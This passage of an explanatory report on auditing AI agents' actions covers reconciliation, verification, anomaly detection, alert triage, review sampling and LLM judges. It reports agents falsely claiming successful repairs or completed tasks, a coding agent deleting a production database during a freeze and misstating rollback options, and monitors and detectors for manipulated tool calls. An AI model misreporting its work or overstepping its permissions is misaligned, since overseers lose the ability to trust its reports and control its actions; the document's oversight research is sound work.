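A refund through an outside processor usually can't be held open in this way. For outside services, EffectMatch restricts the request beforehand and reads back the result afterwards. It can then stop any work that depends on a wrong result, but can't undo the result itself.

With a nightly reconciliation, the retailer can likewise still use the three verdicts, the completeness test and the rule that dependent work waits until someone has resolved a difference. But it can no longer reject a wrong refund before the customer receives it.

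Comparing the log with the processor's record also leaves out A, because a log entry contains what the software recorded, which may differ from what anyone approved. For the headphones, A would be a refund of $180 on order 58213 to the original card, with everything else unchanged. The retailer could calculate this from the order and the returns policy. If it does so only after the refund, it has an expected outcome but not an approval.

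The level of detail a check compares also matters. In one of the tests, a customer wanted to cancel the unshipped part of an order, a phone case priced at 35, so the approved outcome included a refund of 35. When the researchers changed the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected it. A check that only counted refunds would have passed it. Similarly, a count can't distinguish two imports of 200 customer records that differ in one customer's name.

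#### How well it worked

The researchers introduced faults and counted how many wrong results each method accepted. On three database tasks, hidden triggers added a write, removed a row or altered a value without changing the agent's command. EffectMatch rejected all 27 faulty runs. A rule that inspected only the command had no basis for rejecting any of them.

On twelve business tasks in shopping, customer support and travel, EffectMatch rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result and accepted all 36 clean ones. A simpler method, which cancelled the work whenever a tool returned an error, accepted every run with an omitted write, an altered value or an extra change. The researchers also duplicated a write in 36 further runs, only nine of which ended in a wrong state. EffectMatch rejected those nine and accepted the other 27. A reviewer therefore needs to see the result to tell whether a repeated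 call did any harm.

A separate experiment suggests that a reviewer can learn little from the request alone. Researchers prepared 38 pairs of cases in which the requests looked the same but one case had a hidden effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reviewed the requests and let 8 through, so it allowed 8 of the clean cases and stopped 30 of the harmful ones. A reviewer who sees identical requests can allow more clean cases only by also allowing more harmful ones. A comparison made after execution classified all 76 cases correctly.

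These results are good evidence that the comparison works when A is right and E is complete, but much weaker evidence that it would work in a real company, where both are hard to obtain. The researchers chose the faults themselves and ran the business tasks in local simulators. They wrote independent approvals for only 15 tasks. EffectMatch also passed a broader test on 206 tasks, but there A was the saved result of an earlier clean run, which a retailer does not have for a new complaint.

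Their test with a real outside service was also narrow. They changed issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and read back five fields. The check detected all 40 altered titles but did not identify who had altered them.

EffectMatch itself sometimes needs a later reconciliation. In 90 test runs, the researchers stopped the program after it had saved the correct result but before it had saved the verdict. The next program would not continue until someone had reconciled the records.

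### Why the agent's own report is not a second record

The retailer cannot confirm refunds by asking the agent each evening whether they all went through and comparing its answer with the log. The answer and the log both depend on the replies that the tools returned, so a wrong or missing reply can cause the same error in both. Zhang and colleagues therefore rule out letting the agent supply either A or E.

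In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted his production database during a freeze on changes. The agent told him he could not roll the database back, but he tried it anyway and the rollback worked.

More systematic evidence comes from tests that compared agents' reports with the state of the system. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents broken software systems to repair. In a stress test using a modified version of one task, an outside process that the agent could not reach restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent had to report whether it had resolved the fault.

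In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported a repair that had not happened, and in the other 6 it correctly reported that the fault remained. On the ordinary version of the task, it repaired the fault and reported this correctly in all 17 runs. Before each false report, the agent had made a test write that succeeded in the short interval before the fault returned, and it had not checked again.

Fu and colleagues used only one agent configuration and offer the result as evidence about their grading method, which caught all 11 false reports. The result does not establish how often agents make false reports in general. The main experiment covered 3,000 runs of ten model configurations on 20 tasks. In 595 runs on tasks with several faults, the agent carried out only part of the reference repair. It declared the work complete in 549 of these, although only 15 of the 595 passed. In 782 failed runs, a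 change was in place when the agent finished but did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger.

For the retailer, the time of the check matters as well as its source. A refund that the processor accepted at noon may have failed by the next day, so the program should read the status again later.

#### Invalid successes

Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026), in *LegacyWorld*, measured false success reports in office work. They built 28 tasks in Windows programs, such as adding a patient to a dental practice's database, and domain experts confirmed that 18 of them resembled real work. Six agents operated the programs through the screen, each time on a fresh virtual machine. After each run, a separate program compared the files and databases with their earlier state. Each run fell into one of four classes:

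| | System in a valid state | System or returned value wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent reported success | Valid success | Invalid success |
| Agent failed, stopped or ran out of time | Valid failure | Invalid failure |

In one invalid success, the agent reported adding a patient and returned a plausible record, but the database had the insurance number 4212505 instead of the correct 1234567890. A valid failure would have been less trouble for the practice, because staff can repeat a task that left no record more easily than they can find and correct a wrong number.

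Depending on the agent, 0% to 28.6% of runs were invalid successes when experts wrote the instructions, and 0% to 32.1% when a model generated them from screen recordings. The two agents at 0% had no invalid successes mostly because they didn't finish their tasks. With the expert instructions, GPT-5.4 completed 3.6% of the tasks correctly and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use completed 7.1%.

A manager who receives a success report needs to know what share of such reports are false, which can be calculated from the published percentages. With the expert instructions, Kimi K2.5 reported success in 20 runs, and 8 of those reports (40%) were false. Claude Opus 4.6 reported success in 25 runs, and 3 of those reports (12%) were false.

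Reintjes and colleagues ran each agent only once for each combination of task and instruction type, so these shares are rough estimates. Some of the invalid successes were wrong answers to lookups, which changed nothing in the database. Newer models may do better.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, with 20 attempts at each, and sorted each failed attempt by its main fault. Wrong state updates, in which a tool call succeeded but left the records wrong, made up 27.8% of the failures of the older model o3-pro, but only 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 1.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5 failed about a third of its attempts, so wrong state updates were the main fault in less than 1% of all its attempts.

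The figure behind this apparent progress probably understates the number of false success reports. Li and colleagues put 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's failures in a category for tool errors, which includes cases where a model continued as if a failed action had succeeded.

*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared making a change with describing it. Agents worked with real calendars, email and notes, and were graded on the final state of these applications. In a second version, two models only had to write out the changes as text, and their scores rose by 6.93 and 4.83 points out of 100. The text version was easier because no tool could fail, so the gap doesn't measure false reports. But it suggests that a reviewer who reads only an agent's description of its work will rate the work too highly.

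The reconciliation should still include the agent's messages, as claims to check. If the agent told a customer that her refund was on its way but the processor has no record of it, the retailer wants to find out before she complains.

### How reconciliation itself fails

#### Two records from one source

Comparing two records is useless if one is a copy of the other. If the retailer's accounting system posts refunds by reading the agent's log, the ledger and the log will agree every night, whatever the processor did. The same problem arises if the "processor's list" is really a table that the retailer's own application fills from the replies it received.

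Adding a second agent as a checker may not help either. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents for different people or organisations worked together. They found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. In one run, the lead agent accepted website text quoted by another agent and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", although all four outlets had reached it through one unchecked message. These agents had no specific instruction to audit each other, so a checker with its own access to the processor could do better, because that access would make its check independent.

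The retailer can check for this problem by tracing how each record gets its data. It can also make a small refund by hand in the processor's own interface and see whether the nightly program reports it as missing from the log. If the program reports nothing, the two lists probably share a source.

#### Side effects outside the comparison

The nightly program compares only refunds, but the agent may be able to take other actions. If it also changed the customer's address and emailed her a discount code, the $180 refund would still match, and nobody would check the other two actions.

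Zhang and colleagues found that the checks in an existing set of test tasks could miss unrequested actions. They added an unrequested reminder to 12 runs, and all 12 still passed because the checks only tested whether the agent had reached its goal. Comparing all the changes to the data revealed every added reminder.

To fix this, the retailer should start from the agent's permissions. For every system that the agent's credentials can change, it should either compare the changes with the agent's account or remove the permission. EffectMatch applies this rule strictly and refuses to run a command if it finds a route to a lasting change that it can neither observe nor block. Few retailers could be that strict with every tool, but they can at least list the uncovered routes so that they know which changes a clean reconciliation leaves out.

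#### Systems without a readable state

With some systems, the retailer has nothing to compare with the agent's account. After an email leaves its server, the retailer can't check the customer's inbox for it. A supplier's service may accept orders but offer no way to list them.

Other systems can be read but keep only the latest value, such as a customer's current address. If the agent changed the address on Monday and the customer changed it back on Tuesday, a check on Wednesday would find nothing wrong, although a parcel may have gone to the wrong house in between. Refunds don't have this problem because the processor stores each one as a separate event, so a refund from March is still there in April. For data that is overwritten, the retailer needs a history of changes or a copy from before and after each action.

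If neither exists, the retailer should record the action as "indeterminate" and count it separately from the matches. It can look for indirect evidence, such as a delivery notice for an email or the supplier's monthly invoice. Before connecting the agent to a new system, the retailer can also check whether that system has a record that someone other than the agent can read.

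## Deciding which exceptions a person must see

Some exceptions are unresolved mismatches, like the eight on 14 March that each went to an owner. The retailer can also find exceptions with fixed rules, such as "flag any refund above $200 that has no approval record", or with anomaly scores, which measure how far an action departs from the agent's usual behaviour.

All three methods miss some problems. A fixed rule finds only the faults its author thought of. Matching records can't reveal that a customer lied about her headphones. An anomaly score can miss a wrong refund that looks ordinary, and it also flags rare but harmless actions.

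SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives an example that combines rules with a simple score. The system raises an alert if an agent's credential comes from an unexpected place, if the agent calls a tool not on the list for its task, if its output exceeds the historical average by more than three standard deviations, or if it makes more outside calls than its delegation allows. To set these limits, the retailer must know what each agent is allowed to do. SC Media concedes that most organisations lack a register detailed enough for this, and suggests starting with a hand-kept list of the agents that do high-consequence work.

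### Checking a rule against an incomplete log

A single missing field can make a rule undecidable, as Nian and colleagues showed. But most rules have several parts, and a log often settles some of them. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, describe an algorithm that decides the parts it can and returns the remainder for a person or for a later check. They divide a rule into atoms, which are elementary statements such as "a supervisor approved this refund". In a given log, each atom is true, false or unknown. The algorithm takes a log L and a rule φ, and returns the remaining rule ψ:

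reduce(L, φ) = ψ

Suppose the retailer has a rule that, for every refund above $200, a supervisor must approve it beforehand, the evidence must support the customer's claim, and the goods must come back within 30 days.

The log for 14 March includes the $180 for the headphones, $240 for a coffee machine with an earlier approval, and $310 for a camera with no approval record.

1. The algorithm finds the refunds above $200. The headphones drop out, leaving the coffee machine and the camera.
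2. For the coffee machine, the approval is on record, so that atom is true and disappears from the rule.
3. Whether the evidence supports the claim is a matter of judgement, so this atom stays. The return of the goods lies in the future, so it stays too.
4. For the camera, the answer depends on whether the log has every approval. If it does, the atom is false and the refund broke the rule. If supervisors sometimes approve refunds by email, the atom is unknown and someone has to search the emails.
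5. On 2 April, the warehouse records the return of the coffee machine. The algorithm runs again on the remaining rule and the longer log, and only one question is left: did the evidence support the claim?

The reviewer therefore answers one question about the coffee machine instead of checking the whole rule. An atom can also be unknown because the data are in another system. For example, the personnel database may be the only record of who was a supervisor that day.

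Garg and colleagues prove that each run of the algorithm ends. They also prove that the remainder is equivalent to the original rule however the log grows, and that it contains only atoms the log left unknown. The proofs assume that a log gains information but never changes a settled answer, so if staff correct a refund from $180 to $280, the program has to check that refund again under the original rule.

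How much a machine can settle depends on the rules. Garg and colleagues applied the method to the 84 clauses on disclosing patient data in HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They estimated that the algorithm could settle every atom in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the atoms in another 24. The other 43 leave more for people to do. Later, in *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), they ran the algorithm on simulated logs and found it fast enough for practical use, but they did not measure how long people need for the remaining questions.

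### Anomaly scores

To score an action, a program needs a baseline of normal behaviour, which usually covers the order, arguments, volume and time of day of tool calls. The refund agent might normally read the order, read the returns policy and issue one refund. A run that issued three refunds without reading the policy would get a high score. *TraceAegis* (2025) builds its baseline from the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls at the gateway, because a company may have no access to an agent's prompts or reasoning.

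Volume is the easiest part to score. The agent averages about 14 refunds an hour. If the standard deviation is 4, a limit three standard deviations above the average flags any hour with more than 26. If most customers write at midday, though, a single limit would flag busy lunchtimes and miss 20 refunds at four in the morning, so the program needs a separate baseline for each hour of the week.

Abnormal sequences of actions are harder to detect. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first turned each step of a run into a list of numbers and averaged the lists. The averaging hid the abnormal steps, and the detectors scored below 0.70 on F1, a measure that combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are real (1 is perfect). Comparing each run with the task it was meant to fulfil raised F1 to about 0.82, but this method ignored the order of the steps and worked poorly across different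 trace formats. *TrajAD* (2026) reports that general-purpose language models also perform poorly at recognising anomalous runs, in which a step can look reasonable on its own but be wasteful in context.

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested what information a detector needs by training detectors on 605 ordinary agent sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had manipulated the tool calls or their results. With only tool names, response lengths and a number derived from a hash of the arguments, a detector ranked a random attacked session above a random ordinary one 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the text of the arguments and responses, the figure was between 89% and 97.5%, depending on the type of detector. A retailer that keeps only hashes in its audit trail will therefore need the separate store of raw data for this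 check as well.

Even with the full text, one of Zavrak's detectors caught only 37% of the attacks that changed just the arguments, in a small sample of 57. This is a problem for the retailer, because a refund on the wrong order differs from a correct one only in its arguments.

Zavrak also found that a common way of testing detectors inflates their scores. When the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, the detector without text scored 90% instead of 64%, because it had learned to recognise the tasks. His own results may still be somewhat too high, because all the attacked sessions came from one model and the ordinary ones from eight, so the detectors could have learned that model's style.

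### The base-rate problem

Suppose 10 of the month's 10,000 refunds are wrong, and a detector catches 90% of the wrong ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the correct ones. That sounds like a good detector, but most of its alerts are false:

real alerts = 0.9 × 10 = 9

false alerts = 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

Only 9 of the 109 alerts, about 8%, concern a wrong refund, because the base rate, the share of all refunds that are wrong, is so low. There are 999 correct refunds for every wrong one, so flagging even a small share of the correct ones produces far more alerts than flagging the wrong ones.

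| False-alarm rate | Real alerts | All alerts | Share that are real | Work at 10 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 9 | 19 | 47% | 3 hours |
| 1% | 9 | 109 | 8% | 18 hours |
| 7.1% | 9 | 718 | 1.3% | 120 hours |

The last row uses the lowest false-alarm rate that Zavrak measured on his main dataset, from a detector that caught 92.7% of attacks. The row is only an illustration, because he tested for attacks in whole sessions, not for mistakes in single refunds. Other detectors may be far worse. Zavrak cites one with a false-alarm rate of 66.7%, which would flag about 6,700 refunds a month.

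In every row, one of the ten wrong refunds raises no alert at all, and the retailer can find it only by sampling.

Raising the threshold at which a score triggers an alert usually removes some real alerts along with the false ones. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false alerts from 100 to 10 and the real ones from 9 to 6. Staff save about 15 hours a month, and the retailer misses three more wrong refunds. If each refund is below $200, the retailer loses less than $600, so the higher threshold may be worth it.

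That calculation is wrong if the three refunds share a cause that is still active, since catching the first could have prevented hundreds more. It is also wrong for actions that do more harm than the amount of money involved suggests, such as sending one customer's data to another. The retailer should therefore set a separate threshold for each type of action.

### What happens when people receive too many alerts

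Most evidence on alert fatigue, people's tendency to pay less attention as alerts multiply, comes from computer security teams. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) reports that false alarms are still these teams' biggest operational burden. In a survey covered by Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025), 67% of teams averaged more than 2,000 alerts a day, and teams spent an average of 14.1 hours a week on false ones.

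Nearly half of security alerts go uninvestigated, according to SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026). By its calculation, an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) gives a lower figure of 28%, from a survey of 250 professionals. In that survey, 60% said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a material incident.

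The exact figures deserve little trust, because security companies that sell products meant to reduce alerts commissioned or sponsored at least three of these four publications. The surveys also cover attacks on computer networks, not the actions of AI agents. Still, they all report that teams leave a large share of their alerts unread, and a refund team with 718 alerts a month and a few spare hours would probably do the same.

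### From alert to closed case

Grouping alerts reduces the reviewer's work without hiding any of them. If new instructions cause the agent to overpay 60 customers, the reviewer should receive one case with 60 refunds attached. The program can group alerts by order, customer, card, instruction version or time. Grouping also shows how alerts are connected. SANS Institute (2026) reported in June that security staff complain of "too many alerts that do not connect". A reviewer might look at one harmless refund and close the whole group, so the program should require a common cause that applies to every item.

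The retailer then has to decide which case comes first. The amount matters, but so does whether anyone can still reverse the action:

| Exception | Can the retailer reverse it? | Possible deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund $3 too high | Hardly worth trying | One week |
| $310 refund without approval | Perhaps, if the customer cooperates | Same day |
| Wrong delivery address, parcel still in the warehouse | Yes, until the parcel leaves | Before dispatch |
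| One customer's data sent to another | No | One hour |

The wrong address does no harm if someone corrects it in time, so the deadline for correcting it depends on the warehouse's schedule. Nobody can undo the disclosure of the data, but a quick response can stop the agent from sending more.

If nobody has opened a case by halfway to its deadline, the program should send it to a second person. If the deadline passes, the case should go to a manager with the authority to stop the agent. The agent works through the night, so someone with that authority has to be available then too.

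When reviewers close a case, they should record the alert, the version of the rule that triggered it, which records they opened, what they found, what they corrected, and when. They should have at least four findings to choose from: the action was wrong, the action was right, the log was wrong, or the reviewer could not tell. Without the last option, reviewers will probably mark doubtful cases as false alarms, and engineers who use these records to set the alert threshold will then raise it too far.

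### Sequences whose steps are each permitted

Ten refunds of $150 to the same card, spread over four customer accounts, each pass the $200 rule, match the processor's records and have an ordinary amount. Only someone who adds them up will see that $1,500 went to one card. Surapani and colleagues consider limits on such totals one of the main unsolved problems in controlling what agents may do.

The retailer can write rules for sequences of actions. For example, it can flag any order whose refunds total more than the price paid, any card that receives more than $500 in refunds in 30 days, and any refund that follows a refused attempt on the same order. These rules still catch only combinations that somebody foresaw.

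AI developers face the same problem with agents that work alone for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of such a model, steps that looked acceptable one at a time could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole run so far. If it finds signs that the model is crossing a boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

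OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI assessed its own system and gives no false-alarm rate. It calls the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned the system to interrupt users less often, so false alarms were evidently a problem here too.

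### Signs that the process is failing

A growing queue is the easiest sign to measure. If 30 alerts arrive each day and staff close 25, the backlog reaches 150 after a month, and a new alert waits six days for a reviewer. By then, every deadline in the table except the first has passed. The average age of open alerts is a better warning than the number of alerts closed, because staff can close many easy alerts while the difficult ones get older.

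Very fast closures suggest that reviewers have stopped reading the alerts, since nobody can read a complaint and look at a photograph in four seconds. But a reviewer may also have closed 60 alerts together after finding their common cause. The retailer can tell the difference by checking whether the reviewer opened the trace, if it records who opens traces. Alerts may also go unread because they appear somewhere staff don't look. SC Media warns that a separate monitoring system for agents becomes "a second console nobody watches", and recommends sending agent alerts to the tools that staff already use.

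A rule that never fires is harder to interpret, because the agent may never have broken it or a renamed log field may have disabled it, and the dashboard looks the same in both cases. The retailer can test whether the rule still works by regularly adding a clearly marked test record, such as a $240 refund without approval, and checking that an alert reaches a person.

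## Sampling the remaining actions for human review

Reviewing alerts shows the retailer only how many of the flagged refunds were wrong. To find out how many wrong refunds the detector misses, someone has to read refunds it didn't flag.

Such a review can also find faults that nobody wrote a rule for. For example, the agent may have accepted the same photograph of broken headphones from 30 different customers.

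### Choosing the sample

| Sample | How the retailer chooses refunds | Example | Does it support an estimate for all refunds? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Every refund has the same chance | 500 of the 10,000 | Yes |
| Stratified | Random draws within separate groups | All refunds above $200, and 300 of the others | Yes, after weighting |
| Risk-weighted | The chance rises with the amount or an anomaly score | 1% chance for a $10 refund, 15% for a $150 refund | Yes, after weighting, if no refund has a zero chance |
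| Targeted | Reviewers pick what looks suspicious | 50 refunds to new accounts | No |

Targeted samples usually find more bad refunds per hour of review, and they are the right way to follow up a suspicion. But the retailer can generalise to all refunds only if it knows each refund's chance of selection. Suppose reviewers pick 500 refunds by judgement and find 9 bad ones. The other 9,500 could all be fine or all be bad, so the month's total lies somewhere between 9 and 9,509. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives limits of this kind for checks on model answers. Random selection allows a much narrower estimate.

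The retailer should draw the sample from the payment processor's list, since the agent's log may lack some refunds. It should also spread the sample over the month, because a reviewer who reads all 340 refunds of 14 March can't find a fault that began on 20 March. If a chosen refund has no trace, the reviewer should record it as undecidable and not replace it with one that is easier to judge, because refunds with missing records may go wrong more often.

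### How many refunds to review

Suppose a share p of all refunds is bad. A randomly chosen refund is then fine with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all fine with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad refund, this probability must fall to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a reviewer recognises only 80% of bad refunds, 0.8 × p replaces p.

| Share of refunds that are bad | Reviews needed | Reviews needed if the reviewer catches 80% |
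| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 3,740 |

At five minutes each, 299 reviews take about 25 hours and 2,995 take about 250. The formula slightly overstates the number of reviews needed for rare failures, because it assumes reviewers could draw the same refund twice. If exactly 10 of the 10,000 refunds are bad, about 2,590 reviews are enough. That is still about a quarter of the month's refunds, so most retailers can't review enough each month to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. They could combine several months' samples if the agent has not changed in between.

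If reviewers find nothing wrong in a sample of 299 refunds, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all its refunds are bad. That could still mean up to about 100 bad refunds a month.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of calculation to plan how many transcripts of agent test runs to read when looking for flaws in the tests. To rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more, it recommends about 75 transcripts for people who catch 80% of flaws and about 120 for an automated scanner that catches half. For a threshold of 2.5%, it gives 99 transcripts for a perfect reader and 199 for the scanner, but those numbers fit the formula at 3%. At 2.5%, the formula gives 119 and 239.

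Estimating a rate takes more work than ruling out a high one. Mohl and colleagues suggest about 200 transcripts, which gives a margin of error of less than 5 percentage points if the true rate is below 10%. That margin is too wide for a retailer whose failure rate is about 1%. They recommend about 100 confirmed failures for measuring how many a reviewer or scanner misses. At a 1% failure rate, the retailer would have to read a whole month's refunds to find that many.

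### Estimating the total from an uneven sample

In March, the retailer reviews all 200 refunds above $200, because each mistake there is expensive, and a random 300 of the 9,800 smaller ones. The reviewers find 6 bad refunds among the large ones and 3 among the small ones. To estimate the month's total, the retailer scales up each group separately:

bad refunds = 200 × 6/200 + 9,800 × 3/300 = 6 + 98 = 104

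This is 1.04% of all refunds. A manager who divides the 9 bad refunds by the 500 reviewed gets 1.8%, which would mean 180 bad refunds. That estimate is too high because large refunds go wrong more often and make up 40% of the sample but only 2% of the month's refunds.

The same calculation can be done with weights. Each reviewed small refund represents about 33 refunds (9,800/300), and each large one represents only itself. In a risk-weighted sample, a bad $10 refund with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 bad refunds, and a bad $150 refund with a 15% chance counts as about 7. The retailer should not set any refund's chance very low, because a single bad refund could then change the estimate a lot.

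The estimate of 104 is rough because most of it depends on three small refunds. A standard 95% interval for 3 failures in 300 runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, which puts the month's total between about 26 and 290. Choi and colleagues give the variance of such an estimate as a sum over the groups:

variance = Σ W² × (1 − n/N) × S²/n

For each group, W is its share of all refunds, N is the number of refunds in it, and n is the number reviewed. S² measures how much the results vary within the group, and is about p(1 − p) if a share p of the group's refunds is bad. The large refunds add nothing to the variance because reviewers read all of them.

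Neyman allocation, which divides reviews in proportion to N × S, gives the smallest variance. With failure rates of 3% for large refunds and 1% for small ones, the retailer would use about 17 of its 500 reviews on large refunds and the rest on small ones. This would reduce the standard error by about a fifth, but reviewers would probably miss most of the six expensive mistakes. The retailer has to decide how to divide review time between measuring the failure rate and finding costly errors.

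Neyman allocation also requires failure rates that aren't known in advance, though a small pilot sample can give rough values. Choi and colleagues found that a simpler rule, sampling each group in proportion to its size, works almost as well. They took about 8,000 exam answers from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, grouped them by the model's stated confidence and simulated checks of 200 answers. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points with proportional sampling, compared with 2.41 with ideal Neyman allocation and 4.56 when they checked equal numbers from each group.

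The estimates were sound even though stated confidence poorly matched the actual chance that an answer was right. A retailer can likewise group refunds by an anomaly score it doesn't fully trust.

### Language models as reviewers

An LLM judge can read far more refunds than people can, so the retailer might want it to replace human reviewers. Researchers usually test judges by how often they agree with people, but this can hide serious failures. If 1% of refunds are bad, a judge that passes everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) instead measured what share of real defects an automated check caught.

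The study examined an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, in English and Mandarin. The agent searches the menu, fills the customer's cart and should place an order only after the customer confirms it. A test program generated the conversations, each with five to nine customer messages. An LLM judge passed or failed each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could note a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed overall. Human reviewers then read every conversation in full, including the tool calls, and recorded recurring faults.

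In one batch, people found 9 recurring faults, and the automated check caught 2 of them (22%). With so few faults, the true share could be from 6% to 55%. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none of them, while human review confirmed 23 defects. The "one in five" in the title comes from a rough estimate of 18% across all batches.

Many of the misses came from how the system handled the judge's output. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a suspected-bug note on 125, and 114 of these notes described problems with order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The judge's scoring sheet had no category for such problems, and 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice". The gate did not use the scores or the notes and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed test, so all 220 conversations passed. In an earlier set of 381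 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not answered.

Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that the judge often detects defects and that the system then discards its findings. They checked the code and the logs, so the claim that findings are discarded is well supported. The claim that the judge often detects defects is less certain, because they sorted the notes by keyword and do not report how many matched a defect that people had confirmed. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, whereas two people who read a sample of 80 found defects in 19% and 11%. If the two sets are comparable, many of the notes were false alarms, and a gate that acted on every note would fail more than half of all conversations.

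The judge also had trouble detecting some defects. It did fairly well with made-up statistics and replies in the wrong language, which a reader can see in a single message, but much worse when the evidence was spread over several messages. In one test, a customer asked what was in the cart, then mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's response, a reviewer has to compare the allergy with the contents of the cart. The refund agent could make a similar mistake by issuing a second refund for a complaint it had settled ten messages earlier. Zhang, Wang and Lei suggest giving the judge the state of the order before and after each step, but they have not tested this.

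This evidence comes from one deployment, and all three researchers work at Lumivate, apparently the company behind the agent. The count of 23 defects depends on a single analyst. The test program also generated many conversations of the kind the gate handled worst, so the gate might miss a smaller share with real customers. Still, the results support their advice to treat automated judging as "a regression floor", an easy check that known faults have not returned.

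Other tests show that a judge's performance depends heavily on what it looks for. Mohl and colleagues built scanners that caught between 17% and 93% of the flaws people had confirmed, depending on the type of flaw and the model.

### Correcting a judge's count

If the retailer knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the judge's count. Sensitivity is the share of bad refunds that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of correct refunds that it passes. The flagged refunds include the bad ones that the judge caught and the correct ones that it flagged by mistake:

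flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 2% of refunds, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%:

true rate = (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.59 ≈ 1.7%

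About 170 of the 10,000 refunds are therefore bad. The judge flagged about 102 of them, missed 68, and also flagged 98 correct refunds.

Small errors in the inputs can change the estimate a great deal. If the judge's specificity is 98.5% instead of 99%, the estimate falls to about 0.9%. To measure specificity to within half a percentage point, people would have to check the judge's verdicts on about 1,500 correct refunds.

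The correction fails when the judge flags nothing. With the same error rates, the formula gives −1.7%, which is impossible. If the retailer assumes the judge never raises false alarms, the formula gives zero, whatever the judge's sensitivity. The ordering agent's gate flagged none of the 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. A gate that isn't connected to the judge's findings flags none of these defects however many there are, so the correction can't estimate their number from the gate's count.

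Error rates may also differ from one set of refunds to another. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis of three judges that graded agents on web tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not repeat the analysis and caution that length may not be the cause of the difference.

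They also simulated four agents and corrected a judge's verdicts with one fixed pair of error rates. The average error in the corrected success rates was as high as 24.5 percentage points, and the method never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. A retailer that measured its judge's error rates on short complaints should therefore measure them again before using the judge on long disputes.

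Measuring a judge model's error rates can take more human work than the judge saves. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings in which one model judged another's exam answers, and compared correcting the judge's count with having people check a random sample. The judge reduced human work in only 6 pairings on text questions and in none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its count would have taken four times as many human labels as checking answers directly.

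### Combining judge scores with human reviews

A safer design also uses the judge's verdicts but corrects them with a random human sample from the same refunds. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes a version with two stages. The judge first scores every refund, with 1 for bad and 0 for good, and people then review a random subset. If every refund has the same chance of human review, the estimate is:

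estimated rate = average judge score over all refunds + average of (human score − judge score) over the reviewed refunds

Suppose the judge flags 2% of the 10,000 refunds. People review 500 at random, including 10 that the judge flagged, and find that 8 of the 500 are bad. The correction is (8 − 10)/500 = −0.4%, so the estimated rate is 1.6%. The retailer doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity. If the judge flags nothing, the estimate is the rate that people found in their sample. A bad judge can make the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

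How much human work this saves depends on R², the share of the variation in human verdicts that the judge's scores predict. In Kim's example, the retailer wants an estimate as precise as 200 human reviews alone would give. It has 2,000 judge scores with an R² of 0.7, so it needs only 65 human reviews. More judge scores would hardly help, because the number of human reviews can't fall below 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60.

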